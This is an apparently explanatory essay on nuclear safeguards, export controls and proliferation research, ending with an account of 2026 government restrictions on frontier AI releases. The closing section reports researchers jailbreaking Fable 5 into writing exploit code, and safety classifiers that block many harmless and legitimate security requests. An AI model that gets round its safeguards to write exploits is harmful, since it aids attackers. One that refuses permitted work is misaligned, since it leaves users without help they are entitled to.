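The treaty also required too little of suppliers. They could sell to a country outside the treaty as long as inspections covered the exported items, so countries that never joined, such as India, Israel and Pakistan, could buy reactors and face fewer inspections than members.

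### How inspectors look for missing material

In 1971 governments agreed on a standard text for full-scope safeguards agreements. The safeguards are meant to detect the diversion of a significant quantity of nuclear material, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, in time for other governments to respond.

The work resembles an audit. The state declares its nuclear material and gives the agency the design of every plant that will hold any. Inspectors compare the design with the building and look for ways material could leave unnoticed. The plant's operator keeps accounts and reports what arrives and leaves. When the operator takes stock, usually once a year, inspectors check the result by counting fuel elements, weighing containers, measuring radiation and sending samples to the agency's laboratory near Vienna. Between visits, cameras and seals help them tell whether anyone has moved the material.

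The accounts then have to balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Counting the fuel at a small research reactor is fairly simple. If the site started the year with 40 fuel elements, received 10 and shipped 6, inspectors should find 44, and they would notice if one were missing. They also check whether the reactor ran as recorded, because the staff could have used unrecorded hours to make plutonium.

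A plant that handles liquids and powders is much harder to check, since every measurement has some error. Japan designed its reprocessing plant at Rokkasho to separate about 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year. A 1 percent error would be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors at such plants take stock more often and rely heavily on cameras, because they could not tell from the yearly accounts that enough plutonium for one bomb was missing.

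How often the agency inspects depends on how quickly a country could turn the material into a bomb. It tries to detect the diversion of separated plutonium or unused HEU within a month, plutonium in used fuel within three months, and LEU within a year. A month leaves little or no margin for unused HEU, which a prepared country could turn into metal parts within weeks.

If a government cannot explain a discrepancy, the agency's board can refer the case to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto a response. In 1946, Baruch had wanted to rule out that veto. Jessica Varnum argued in Nuclear Engineering International that Atoms for Peace put too much faith in inspections as a deterrent, and that none of the later measures provided for punishing cheaters.

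### What inspectors cannot catch

Accounting for nuclear material can reveal that some has left a declared plant, but it cannot reveal an undeclared plant. Before the 1990s inspectors mostly visited declared sites, so they missed Iraq's secret enrichment program.

Governments responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives the IAEA wider access. According to the Arms Control Association (2026), inspectors can visit places that hold no nuclear material, such as centrifuge factories, and ask to visit undeclared sites. States also have to report more of their research and imports. Inspectors can take environmental samples, for example by wiping a surface with a cloth, which may pick up particles that show how far uranium was enriched there. So far, 144 states and Euratom have ratified a protocol. Ozga (2001) thought the system was moving back toward the principles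 that governments had dropped after the 1940s.

The protocol has solved only part of the problem. Centrifuges fit into small or underground buildings, so inspectors need some clue about where to look. A government can also stop cooperating, as Iran did when it suspended the protocol in 2021.

Accounting cannot track trained people either. The protocol requires states to report some research, but a chemist who has learned reprocessing can still move to a weapons laboratory unnoticed.

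A state can also leave the treaty on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Its full-scope safeguards normally end with its membership, and the treaty does not require it to return what it acquired as a member. North Korea joined in 1985 but did not let inspectors begin work until 1992. Within months, their samples showed that it had probably separated more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 1993, suspended that decision, and left in 2003, three years before its first nuclear test. Inspections had detected the problem, but other governments could not agree on a response that would stop the program.

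### The Nuclear Suppliers Group and the 1978 Act

India's 1974 test did not violate the NPT, because India had never joined, so the suppliers had to change their export rules. Seven of them, including the Soviet Union and France, met in London in 1975. France's presence mattered because it sold reactors but did not join the treaty until 1992. The meetings led to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published its first guidelines in 1978. Buyers had to accept safeguards on what they bought and promise not to use it in any nuclear explosion, which removed the ambiguity that had let India call its test peaceful.

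The guidelines also called for restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants. West Germany had agreed in 1975 to supply Brazil with both, and French companies had arranged to build reprocessing plants in South Korea and Pakistan. Under American pressure, South Korea gave up its plan in 1976, and France pulled out of the Pakistani project in 1978, after which Pakistan relied on its centrifuges.

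The Nuclear Suppliers Group took until 1992 to make full-scope safeguards a general condition of major sales. In 2011 it added a rule that buyers of enrichment or reprocessing technology should have an Additional Protocol or take part in a regional inspection system. The group now has 48 members, but its guidelines are not binding.

The United States moved faster with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which President Jimmy Carter signed in March 1978. It made full-scope safeguards a condition of American exports to countries not recognized as nuclear-weapon states. It also tightened the terms of every new agreement for cooperation. The buyer has to keep American material under safeguards permanently, protect it from theft and get American consent before enriching, reprocessing or transferring it. If the buyer tests a nuclear device or breaks its safeguards agreement, the United States can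 demand its exports back.

These terms address several weaknesses in the exports of the 1950s. A country that wanted American heavy water would now have to open all its nuclear plants to inspectors, including any it had built itself. Permanent safeguards also formally continue after a country leaves the NPT, although a government that has expelled inspectors may ignore that promise too.

India's Tarapur power station soon became a test of the law, because it ran on American fuel under an older agreement. In 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to license more shipments because India did not accept full-scope safeguards. Carter overruled the commission to protect relations with India. The House voted to block the shipments, but the Senate allowed them by 48 votes to 46. France took over as supplier in 1982. The new rules had therefore lost the United States a customer without changing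 India's policy.

### The exemption for India

The United States also initiated the exemption that India received in 2008. President George W. Bush wanted closer relations with India, and in 2006 Congress passed the Hyde Act, which let him waive the full-scope requirement for India. The Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India too in September 2008, after heavy American lobbying, and Congress approved the U.S.-India nuclear cooperation agreement the next month.

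India agreed to place 14 of its 22 power reactors under IAEA safeguards and to sign an Additional Protocol that critics consider weaker than the standard version. It kept its weapons and the other eight reactors outside inspection.

Supporters argued that some inspections were better than none in India, which would not give up its bombs. Critics answered that imported fuel would free India's scarce domestic uranium for weapons, and that India was getting most of the treaty's benefits without joining. The fairness objection is hard to refute, since dozens of countries had given up weapons for the same access. China later sold more reactors to Pakistan, which also rejects full-scope safeguards. China said an older contract covered the sale, so the sale might have gone ahead even without the Indian exception.

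The Bush administration expected the deal with India to lead to reactor sales, but according to the Arms Control Association, no U.S. company has sold India a reactor since.

### Recovering the highly enriched uranium

Restricting new exports did not remove the HEU already abroad. Varnum cites a count that the United States had sent more than 25 tons to 30 countries. In 1978 the Energy Department began a program at Argonne, where the AEC had run its reactor school, to develop LEU fuel for research reactors.

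The engineers had to fit more than four times as much uranium into the same space, because one gram of uranium-235 comes in about 1.1 grams of 90 percent enriched uranium but about 5.1 grams of 19.75 percent enriched uranium. Denser materials, especially a uranium-silicon compound that American regulators approved in 1988, made this possible for most reactors.

In 1992 Congress allowed HEU exports only to reactors whose operators agreed to convert to LEU fuel once a suitable one was available. By the early 2020s the United States and its partners had converted more than 100 reactors and isotope plants or confirmed that they had closed. Some of the most powerful research reactors, including several in the United States, still needed HEU because no available LEU fuel was dense enough.

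Recovering exported fuel went less well. The United States stopped accepting used HEU fuel from foreign research reactors at the end of 1988 and resumed in 1996. In 2004 the Energy Department's inspector general reported that the return program covered about 5.2 tons of American HEU and would probably recover only half of that. The department had no plan to recover another 12.3 tons. Total exports were about 25 tons, so roughly 7 or 8 tons had probably already come back or been used up in reactors, and the United States would probably recover less than half of what it had sent. Russia took back more than two tons of Soviet-supplied HEU.

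Varnum wrote in 2013 that nearly 100 tons of civilian highly enriched uranium remained worldwide, in fresh and used fuel. That total includes uranium that countries produced for their own reactors.

### American export policy since 2025

On 23 May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered an effort to sell reactors abroad. He told the State Department to pursue 20 new agreements for cooperation, according to a summary by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Deploys Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security* (2025) says the purpose is to open new markets to American companies. China and Russia now dominate reactor exports, so the commercial argument resembles the one American manufacturers made against Britain in the 1950s.

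The United States had 26 nuclear cooperation agreements in force in September 2026 (Menton, 2026, *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*). It had 41 in 1960, but a single agreement with Euratom now covers the whole European Union. Only the agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Taiwan meet what officials call the "gold standard", under which a country gives up enrichment and reprocessing and accepts the Additional Protocol.

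The most disputed new agreement is with Saudi Arabia. The two governments had discussed cooperation since 2008, but Saudi Arabia would not accept the protocol or give up enrichment. The Trump administration dropped both demands, and energy ministers signed the agreement in July 2026. It would run for 30 years and could bring orders for American AP1000 power reactors worth tens of billions of dollars, according to The Straits Times' *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact*.

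The U.S.-Saudi nuclear cooperation agreement allows for uranium enrichment, although Trump has said there will be none. The two countries will first spend two years studying whether it makes sense. They could then agree to enrich to 5 percent, and to as much as 20 percent after another study. The United States does not have to supply the technology, and the agreement rules out sharing centrifuge designs. One reported option is an American-run plant that Saudi staff could not enter. *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) points out that it is unclear how the United States would stop information from leaking or protect such a plant in a war.

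The two governments negotiated a special safeguards agreement in place of the Additional Protocol. IAEA inspectors could visit the sites of joint work on 24 hours' notice, but the agreement appears to give them no right to visit undeclared sites elsewhere. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, considers the inspection terms satisfactory, according to WPXI's *Trump’s Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces a key Senate vote*.

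Supporters are right that the United States has rarely insisted on the gold standard, and that Russia or China would sell Saudi Arabia reactors. But the only current American partners without an Additional Protocol are Argentina and Brazil, which have a joint inspection system with the IAEA. The lack of one matters more in Saudi Arabia's case because Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that if Iran built a bomb, Saudi Arabia would follow "as soon as possible". Competition is also a weaker argument for sharing enrichment technology than for selling reactors. Russia and China already cooperate with Saudi Arabia, but neither has given it enrichment technology, and Russia prefers to sell fuel along with its reactors.

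Other customers may now ask for the same terms. The Emirates' agreement lets them seek changes if a neighbor gets a better deal, and Menton notes that Washington has already opened the door to enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea.

Trump sent the agreement to Congress on 24 August 2026. He says it depends on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognized Israel, but the agreement's text does not mention the accords. The agreement was due to take effect after 14 December unless both houses voted against it, and in early December the Senate was preparing to vote on a resolution to block it. Trump could veto the resolution. Democrats won both houses in the November elections, and AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) suggests that the new Congress could still make the agreement difficult to carry out.

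## Did civilian assistance spread nuclear weapons?

The dispute over the Saudi agreement is part of an argument older than Atoms for Peace. In March 1946 the Acheson-Lilienthal board wrote that nuclear power and nuclear weapons needed the same industry and technology. If so, helping a country with one also moves it closer to the other. Since the early 2000s political scientists have tested this idea on records of more than 150 countries. They disagree, partly because they count different kinds of help and different steps toward a bomb.

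### Temptation, leverage and demand

Many scientists and officials have believed that civilian nuclear programs spread weapons. Victor Gilinsky, a member of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, wrote in 1978 that nuclear energy programs offered "the quickest, cheapest, and least risky route" to the bomb. In 1983 the physicist John Holdren explained how this could happen even in a country that had no plan to build weapons. Once a government has reactors and trained staff, a bomb costs it much less, so it may decide to build one in a crisis that would not have led it to start from nothing.

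In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) argued that civilian nuclear assistance, even training scientists or supplying research reactors, makes a country more likely to seek nuclear weapons and eventually to get them. He concluded that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist, and he wanted the United States and other suppliers to reconsider their exports.

American officials usually argued that exports gave them influence. A National Security Council paper of December 1957 predicted that American leadership in peaceful uses of nuclear energy would help persuade other countries to accept safeguards. On 23 May 1974, five days after India's nuclear test, a government study still recommended vigorous commercial cooperation as a way to influence foreign programs. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) quotes both documents and makes a modern version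 of the argument. Miller thinks a nuclear energy program makes a bomb technically easier to build but politically harder, because the program attracts spies and inspectors and gives the country something to lose if its suppliers impose sanctions.

Other scholars doubt that civilian aid made much difference either way. Matthew Bunn of Harvard reviewed the record in 2001 and wrote that civilian nuclear energy was "by no means the driving force" behind the spread of weapons. Fred McGoldrick, who studied nuclear trade, observed that most nuclear states had relied on military programs, illegal purchases and deliberate help from countries that already had the bomb. Scott Sagan of Stanford attributed governments' desire for weapons to security threats, domestic politics and prestige. If these scholars are right, a determined government will find another supplier or build what it needs, and a government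 with no motive will not use its reactors to make weapons.

### Help with enrichment, reprocessing and bomb designs

The largest measured effect comes from a kind of help that Atoms for Peace mostly left out. In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) studied sensitive nuclear assistance. A country received it if another state helped it design or build a weapon, gave it a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or helped it build an enrichment or reprocessing plant that could make such material. He excluded scientific exchanges, uranium mining, fuel services and all reactors. He required at least two sources for each case and found twelve recipients, from China in 1958 to Libya and North Korea in 1997.

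Nine countries acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2000, and three of them had received sensitive assistance. The Soviet Union helped China, France helped Israel, and both France and China helped Pakistan. Kroenig thinks such help lets a country skip design work, save money and finish before other governments can stop it. It also passes on skills that people learn only by doing the work. In the early 1980s, for example, Chinese technicians stayed in Pakistan until an enrichment plant was fully running.

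Kroenig then estimated how much this help changed a country's chance of getting the bomb in any given year, adjusting for income, industry, rivalries, alliances, type of government and trade. He estimated that sensitive assistance raised the risk by 711 percent, to about eight times what it would otherwise have been. Among the 18 countries that had weapons programs, it raised the risk by 338 percent, to a little over four times.

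Those estimates are very uncertain. Kroenig's standard errors imply a plausible range of about two to 28 times for the eightfold effect and about 1.1 to 17 times for the fourfold effect. The result held when he removed any one of China, Israel and Pakistan from the data, but it was no longer statistically significant when he removed any two. He pointed out that removing two left only one country that had received help and then built a bomb, which also shows how few cases support the finding.

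A country's own industry had a larger estimated effect than foreign help. Countries that made steel and had at least 5,000 megawatts of generating capacity had about thirty times the risk of other countries.

### Counting the recipients

A count shows why these estimates are hard to interpret. Miller, using a classification by the political scientist Christopher Way, lists 17 countries that pursued nuclear weapons at some point between 1954 and 2009. Way counts a country as pursuing weapons if, for example, its cabinet decided to build them or it developed technology with no other use. The table compares Miller's list with Kroenig's twelve recipients. It leaves out the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, which had the bomb before 1954.

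| Group | Countries | Pursued weapons | Acquired weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received sensitive assistance by 2000 | 12 | 10 | 4 |
| Did not receive it | about 140 | 7 | 3 |

A third of recipients acquired nuclear weapons, counting North Korea, which first tested in 2006, compared with about 2 percent of other countries. But ten of the twelve recipients, all except Japan and Algeria, pursued weapons. Among countries that pursued them, the success rates were about the same. Four of ten recipients succeeded, as did three of the seven countries that had no such help: France, India and South Africa.

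The count is cruder than Kroenig's model, which accounts for when the help arrived and how industrialized each country was. The count also treats all twelve recipients alike, although Kroenig says that Taiwan and Iraq received little. He writes that Egypt was rebuffed in numerous attempts to find a supplier, yet his table lists it as receiving French reprocessing help in 1980.

The comparison also depends on how India is classified. Bhabha bought American designs for the Trombay reprocessing plant, which separated the plutonium for India's bomb. If that sale counted as sensitive assistance, five of eleven recipients would have succeeded, against two of six countries without it. A reader could then conclude that assistance made a clear difference, although only one country would have been reclassified.

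### Training, research reactors and cooperation agreements

Fuhrmann's claim is closer to Atoms for Peace because it covers ordinary civilian aid. *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, his companion article about why governments provide such aid, used a new data set of more than 2,000 civilian cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. In his work on weapons, he found that countries with more agreements were more likely to pursue or acquire nuclear weapons. In his 2012 book, *Atomic Assistance*, he again found that countries with nuclear energy agreements were more likely to pursue weapons.

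Kroenig got a different result when he tested separately whether a country had ever received foreign help building a research or power reactor. Countries that had received such help were less likely to acquire weapons in every version of his model, though the difference was statistically significant only in some. Kroenig suggested that the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty might be working, with countries giving up the bomb in return for civilian help.

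Both men may have measured accurately, since Kroenig asked whether a country ever got help with a reactor, while Fuhrmann counted agreements. An agreement need not lead to a reactor, and in mid-1959 the United States had more than twice as many agreements as research reactors running abroad. The number of agreements a government signed may therefore partly measure how much it wanted a nuclear program, whatever help it received.

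Kroenig and Fuhrmann continued their disagreement in print. *Correspondence* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010) contains responses by Christoph Bluth, Kroenig, Rensselaer Lee and William Sailor to Fuhrmann's article, and Fuhrmann is also a co-author. Kroenig and Fuhrmann agreed that a country's access to technology matters but disagreed about which technology matters, which a supplier needs to know when deciding whether to sell a small research reactor.

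In 2014 Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow studied a third kind of help, technical aid from the IAEA. According to Miller's summary, countries that received aid related to the fuel cycle, the series of steps from mining uranium to handling used fuel, were more likely to pursue or acquire weapons. This finding also bears on the American program, because from 1960 American officials steered smaller countries toward the IAEA. But IAEA members ask for the projects they want, so countries that requested help with the fuel cycle may already have been interested in weapons.

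### Power reactors

Miller asked more narrowly whether countries that generate nuclear electricity, or are building a nuclear power station, are more likely to seek nuclear weapons. He left out research reactors because many countries have one and never build a power station, and because he wanted to inform the debate about new power programs in the Middle East, where several countries already had research reactors.

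His data cover 6,198 country-years (one country in one year) from 1954 to 2000, and his percentages imply that 15 weapons programs started. Countries with a power reactor running or under construction started four in 780 country-years, or 0.51 percent a year. The others started eleven in 5,418, or 0.20 percent. If the first group includes only countries with a running reactor, its rate is the lower one, because only Argentina started a weapons program after its power reactor was running.

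Countries that build power stations also tend to be richer and more industrialized. When Miller adjusted for these differences, the odds of starting a weapons program were 1.4 times as high with an energy program as without one, and the difference was far from statistically significant. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven. He tried three definitions of an energy program, each with three sets of adjustments. In seven of the nine models, countries with energy programs were slightly less likely to pursue weapons, and none of the nine results was significant at the 95 percent level.

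Miller concedes that such rare events make an effect hard to detect, but he thinks a large one would have shown up anyway. He is probably right about an effect as large as Gilinsky's warning suggests. With 15 starts, though, the data cannot rule out a 40 percent increase in the odds, which would matter if dozens of countries built power stations.

An energy program also did not clearly help countries finish a bomb. Four of the nine countries that had one while they pursued weapons succeeded (France, India, Pakistan and South Africa), as did three of the eight that did not (China, Israel and North Korea). The gap widens if North Korea counts as having had an energy program, because an American-led consortium began building a power reactor there in 2002 and stopped the next year. The success rate is then 50 percent with a program and 29 percent without. Miller also checked two other lists of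 weapons programs. One shows no clear advantage for either group. On the other, countries without an energy program succeeded more often, however one classifies North Korea.

Miller and Fuhrmann differ largely because Fuhrmann counts agreements and Miller counts reactors. Miller names 24 countries in Fuhrmann's data that signed agreements related to nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. Five of them, Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria, are also listed as having pursued weapons, and all five failed to get them. Fuhrmann's data count these five as countries that sought the bomb and were promised civilian help, though some may have signed after they began seeking it. Miller's data count them as countries that sought the bomb without an energy program.

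The answer also depends on what counts as spreading weapons. Way distinguishes pursuing weapons from exploring them, which means considering them seriously without taking major steps. He classes Sweden, Switzerland, Romania and Yugoslavia as explorers, although Yugoslavia's leader, Tito, ordered a bomb project in 1974. Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach found 21 countries that had developed enrichment or reprocessing facilities without acquiring weapons, and 15 of these had energy programs. A country with such a facility could build a bomb fairly quickly if it decided to. Someone who worries about that ability will find more harm in civilian nuclear programs than someone who counts only finished bombs.

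### Who sought help, and who got it

All these studies face the same difficulty because countries did not receive nuclear aid at random. A government that already wants a bomb has a strong reason to ask for reactors and training, so the aid may appear to have made the government want one. In Israel, for example, Ben-Gurion ordered a secret study of nuclear explosives in 1955, two years before France agreed to help build Dimona.

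Fuhrmann found in a companion article that suppliers gave civilian aid mainly for strategic reasons, such as strengthening allies. The United States did this when it offered nuclear training to the members of the Baghdad Pact. The same threat could therefore make a country want a bomb and lead a supplier to give it a reactor.

In Kroenig's data, the countries that received sensitive assistance were unusual. They were involved in a lasting rivalry with another country in 76 percent of the years after they received help, compared with 27 percent of years for the comparison group. They were also more than three times as likely to have reached his threshold for industrial capacity. When he compared them only with similar countries, the estimated effect grew to about thirteen times the normal risk. But he could match countries only on characteristics he had measured, and no data set records how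 much a government wanted a bomb.

The bias can also run the other way. If suppliers refused to sell to the most dangerous buyers, civilian aid would look safer than it is. Miller found little sign of this for power reactors. The United States and others tried to keep them out of Libya and Iran, but succeeded only in Libya. Both countries had already begun weapons programs.

The dates give limited evidence on whether civilian programs led to weapons programs. Only five of Miller's 17 countries had started an energy program before they pursued weapons, and in Iran, one of the five, construction had stopped by the time the weapons work began. Pakistan began its weapons program eleven months before its first power reactor started operating. Research reactors fit Fuhrmann's account better, since Pakistan's and Iran's were running years before either country sought a bomb. But Pakistan decided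 to seek a bomb just after losing a war with India, and Iran began during its war with Iraq. Both were severe crises, whereas Holdren argued that governments would need less provocation if they already had the technology.

### Exports as leverage

Sweden offers good evidence that exports could restrain a buyer. Its planners wanted both electricity and plutonium, and in the late 1940s they designed the energy program so that it could supply material for weapons as a side effect. By the early 1960s they relied on American heavy water, and using it for weapons would have violated the spirit of their agreement with the United States. They also lacked a reprocessing plant, which would not have paid for itself as a civilian project until 1975.

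In 1963 Swedish officials concluded that reactors using enriched uranium and ordinary water would be cheaper. The plutonium these reactors make is less suitable for weapons, and Sweden would have to buy the fuel from the United States and accept American inspections. The United States had kept enriched uranium cheap partly to encourage this choice. Sweden never began a full weapons program. Thomas Jonter, a historian of the Swedish program, thinks that combining the civilian and military projects made Sweden dependent on American technology, which gave the United States a way to discourage Sweden from building a bomb. Miller agrees but says other considerations also held Sweden back.

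Most of the Taiwanese officials at a 1977 meeting said they had to accept American demands because nuclear plants would soon supply half of the island's electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. South Korea faced a similar threat while building its first nuclear power station, and Canada joined in the pressure. But both countries also relied on American military support. Miller calls these easy cases for his argument because both were friends of the United States.

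Evidence from countries that did build bombs is less encouraging. The United States never threatened France with sanctions. It waived sanctions against India and Pakistan to pursue other foreign policy goals. South Africa's leaders believed that sanctions would continue because of apartheid even if they gave up their weapons program. Leverage failed when the United States did not want to use it, or when the other government saw nothing to gain by giving in.

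Miller also tested whether energy programs drew attention to secret weapons work, using 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of countries pursuing the bomb. Analysts underestimated the weapons program in 15 percent of assessments of countries with energy programs and 52 percent of the rest. They overestimated it in 48 percent of assessments of countries with energy programs and 15 percent of the rest. Energy programs therefore made analysts more suspicious but only slightly more accurate, with about 37 percent of assessments correct compared with 33 percent. Too much suspicion can still lead to early pressure, and the United States was about three times as likely to impose sanctions in a given year on countries with energy programs as on those without. Miller acknowledges, however, that sanctions by the United States alone have not been very effective at ending weapons programs.

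### What this means for the American program

Kroenig's result has little direct bearing on Atoms for Peace, because the United States is not among the suppliers on his list, which are the Soviet Union, France, Italy, West Germany, China and Pakistan. Wellerstein, reviewing Kroenig's later book, points out that Kroenig's definition also leaves out the American decision to work with Britain on the wartime bomb, which Washington essentially accepted would lead to a British bomb. The AEC kept enrichment secret and did not sell complete reprocessing plants, so it mostly withheld the kinds of assistance Kroenig found dangerous. The published reprocessing papers and the Trombay designs were exceptions, and his yes-or-no measure does not capture the papers.

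Miller's result mainly concerns the power reactors that American companies sold from the 1960s on. It suggests that those sales did not greatly increase the number of countries seeking nuclear weapons, and the Swedish and Taiwanese cases suggest that some sales gave the United States useful influence. It does not show that the program of the 1950s, which delivered mostly training, publications and research reactors, had as little effect on the spread of weapons.

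Fuhrmann's positive finding covers those early exports, but it suffers badly from the selection problem, and Kroenig's test of reactor aid points the other way. The national cases fit a modest version of Fuhrmann's claim. American training and equipment gave several governments useful skills or a cover story. Only India clearly used American material, the heavy water in CIRUS, to make its first bomb, and it could probably have replaced the heavy water.

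These studies estimate the effect of receiving aid from any supplier, so they don't show what would have happened if the United States alone had refused to export. A country that the Americans turned down could sometimes go elsewhere, as Israel did in 1956. Estimating the American share of the effect would require knowing how often another supplier would have stepped in and how good its conditions would have been.

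The data also show whether a country received help but mostly omit the terms. The AEC set much stricter conditions for Israel than for India in the 1950s, but a data set that counts agreements or recipients doesn't distinguish an inspected reactor from an uninspected one. This is a serious gap, because the United States could change the terms of its exports more easily than another government's desire for a bomb.

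## Pressure to release withheld AI models in 2026

In the 1950s the AEC could decide which countries got American reactor fuel because the government owned all of it. Private companies build frontier AI models, and no state owns them in the same way. In 2026 Chinese companies were catching up with American ones. Each company decides whether to sell a finished model, but governments have begun to limit who may use it.

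Most people use frontier models through hosted access, where the model runs on the provider's computers and the provider can monitor or withdraw it. A company can instead publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who downloads the weights can run and modify the model without the company's involvement. The American restrictions of 2026 applied mostly to hosted models.

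### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. The model was unusually good at finding security flaws in software, which is useful to both attackers and defenders. Anthropic gave about 50 organizations access through its Project Glasswing program so they could fix their own software first. WaveSpeed, a software vendor, quotes Anthropic as saying that it did not plan to release this model generally but wanted users to eventually have similar models.

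The partners soon found more than 10,000 serious flaws. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, many of them suppliers of power, water, health care or communications. It said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a general release would need safeguards that it had not yet built and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had built either. It also expected many other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months, perhaps without safeguards.

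One week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners. Anthropic protected Fable 5 with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous-looking requests. It had doubled the staff working on these safeguards in the month before launch. It also set the classifiers to block many harmless requests, because they could not reliably distinguish a defender's question from an attacker's.

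### The Commerce Department order of June 2026

Fable 5 was on the market for three days before Anthropic shut it off. On 12 June, Anthropic received an order to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. The department used export controls, under which giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

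The department did not explain the security concern in its letter. Anthropic later learned that Amazon researchers had found a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or get around its safeguards with carefully chosen prompts. The model had identified several software flaws for them and written code to exploit one. According to Cybersecurity News (2026), reviewers at the National Security Agency (NSA) had also raised concerns.

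Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the flaws were minor and already known. It then gave the same task to eight other models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight could write the same exploit code. The company had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so other researchers could repeat the test. If the result is correct, the order kept very little from attackers.

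The government may also have had other motives. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had called Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use the models for surveillance or autonomous warfare (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). But two weeks after the order, the White House also asked OpenAI, with which it had no such public dispute, to limit a release. That makes it more likely that officials were really worried about cyberattacks.

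The government backed down in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the two models no longer needed an export license, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also refused harmless coding requests more often. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models to test them and their safeguards before release. The company had never objected to government control in principle, and in its June statement it had asked for a legal power to block unsafe releases, with clear procedures and technical evidence.

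### GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

On 26 June OpenAI introduced its GPT-5.6 models. It released the most powerful, GPT-5.6 Sol, to only about 20 partners, all approved by the US government (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*). OpenAI said the government had requested the limit. The company agreed to it as a short-term step while officials worked out a standard process for releases, and expected to release the models more widely "in the coming weeks". The models later reached ordinary ChatGPT users, and by November OpenAI was preparing to retire them.

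OpenAI began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it had rated the model Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level on its risk scale. The public version therefore refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, but approved defenders can apply for fewer restrictions through the Daybreak program.

In November OpenAI gave paying customers GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which it also rated Critical. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó dos modelos nuevos para ChatGPT* (2026), the company acknowledged that its safeguards block some legitimate security research. Daybreak, which gives security specialists access to models with fewer restrictions, still offered only earlier versions, and OpenAI gave no date for adding the new ones.

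| Model | Restricted from | Who decided | Wider access | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7 April | Anthropic | about 150 more organizations on 2 June; no general release by mid-November | 8 weeks for the additional partners |
| Fable 5 | 12 June | Commerce Department | public again on 1 July | 19 days |
| Mythos 5 | 12 June | Commerce Department | more than 100 US organizations from 26 June | 14 days |
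| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June | OpenAI, at the government's request | in ChatGPT by November | "coming weeks", by OpenAI's forecast |
| GPT-6 Astra's advanced cyber functions | 3 September | OpenAI | approved defenders only, as of late November | more than 11 weeks so far |

The table shows that companies released models for general use within weeks but restricted the strongest cyber functions for much longer. Nine weeks after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, the public could use a newer Anthropic model with most of its hacking skills blocked.

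### Commercial pressure

In the 1950s, American reactor makers wanted the government to give them access to technology it owned, whereas AI companies in 2026 already owned their technology and wanted the government to let them sell it. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, and warned that companies would release almost no new frontier models if the government applied the same standard to everyone.

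Investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, and it had filed to sell shares to the public. Bove points out that buyers of those shares would have to worry that the government could switch off its products at any time. That risk also gave Anthropic a strong reason to settle quickly, and it may help explain why the company promised officials so much early access.

Pressure also came from outside Anthropic. At least 100 AI executives, cybersecurity experts and academics wrote to Lutnick and the national cyber director with concerns about the restrictions, according to Combs in *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*. John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, objected for a different reason, fearing that a few people would control a powerful means of expression "without democratic transparency and accountability".

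Customers also complained about the safeguards. When OpenAI announced it would retire GPT-5.6, one user called it the only model "usable for cybersecurity research", according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026). One anonymous complaint is weak evidence, but OpenAI's own admission about blocked security work supports it.

The largest public campaign was for open weights. On 24 July Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organizations published a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, supporting wider use of models that institutions can download and modify. By 3 August more than 270 had signed, according to *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (Scott, 2026). Many signers stood to gain, including Nvidia, which sells the chips that organizations need to run their own models.

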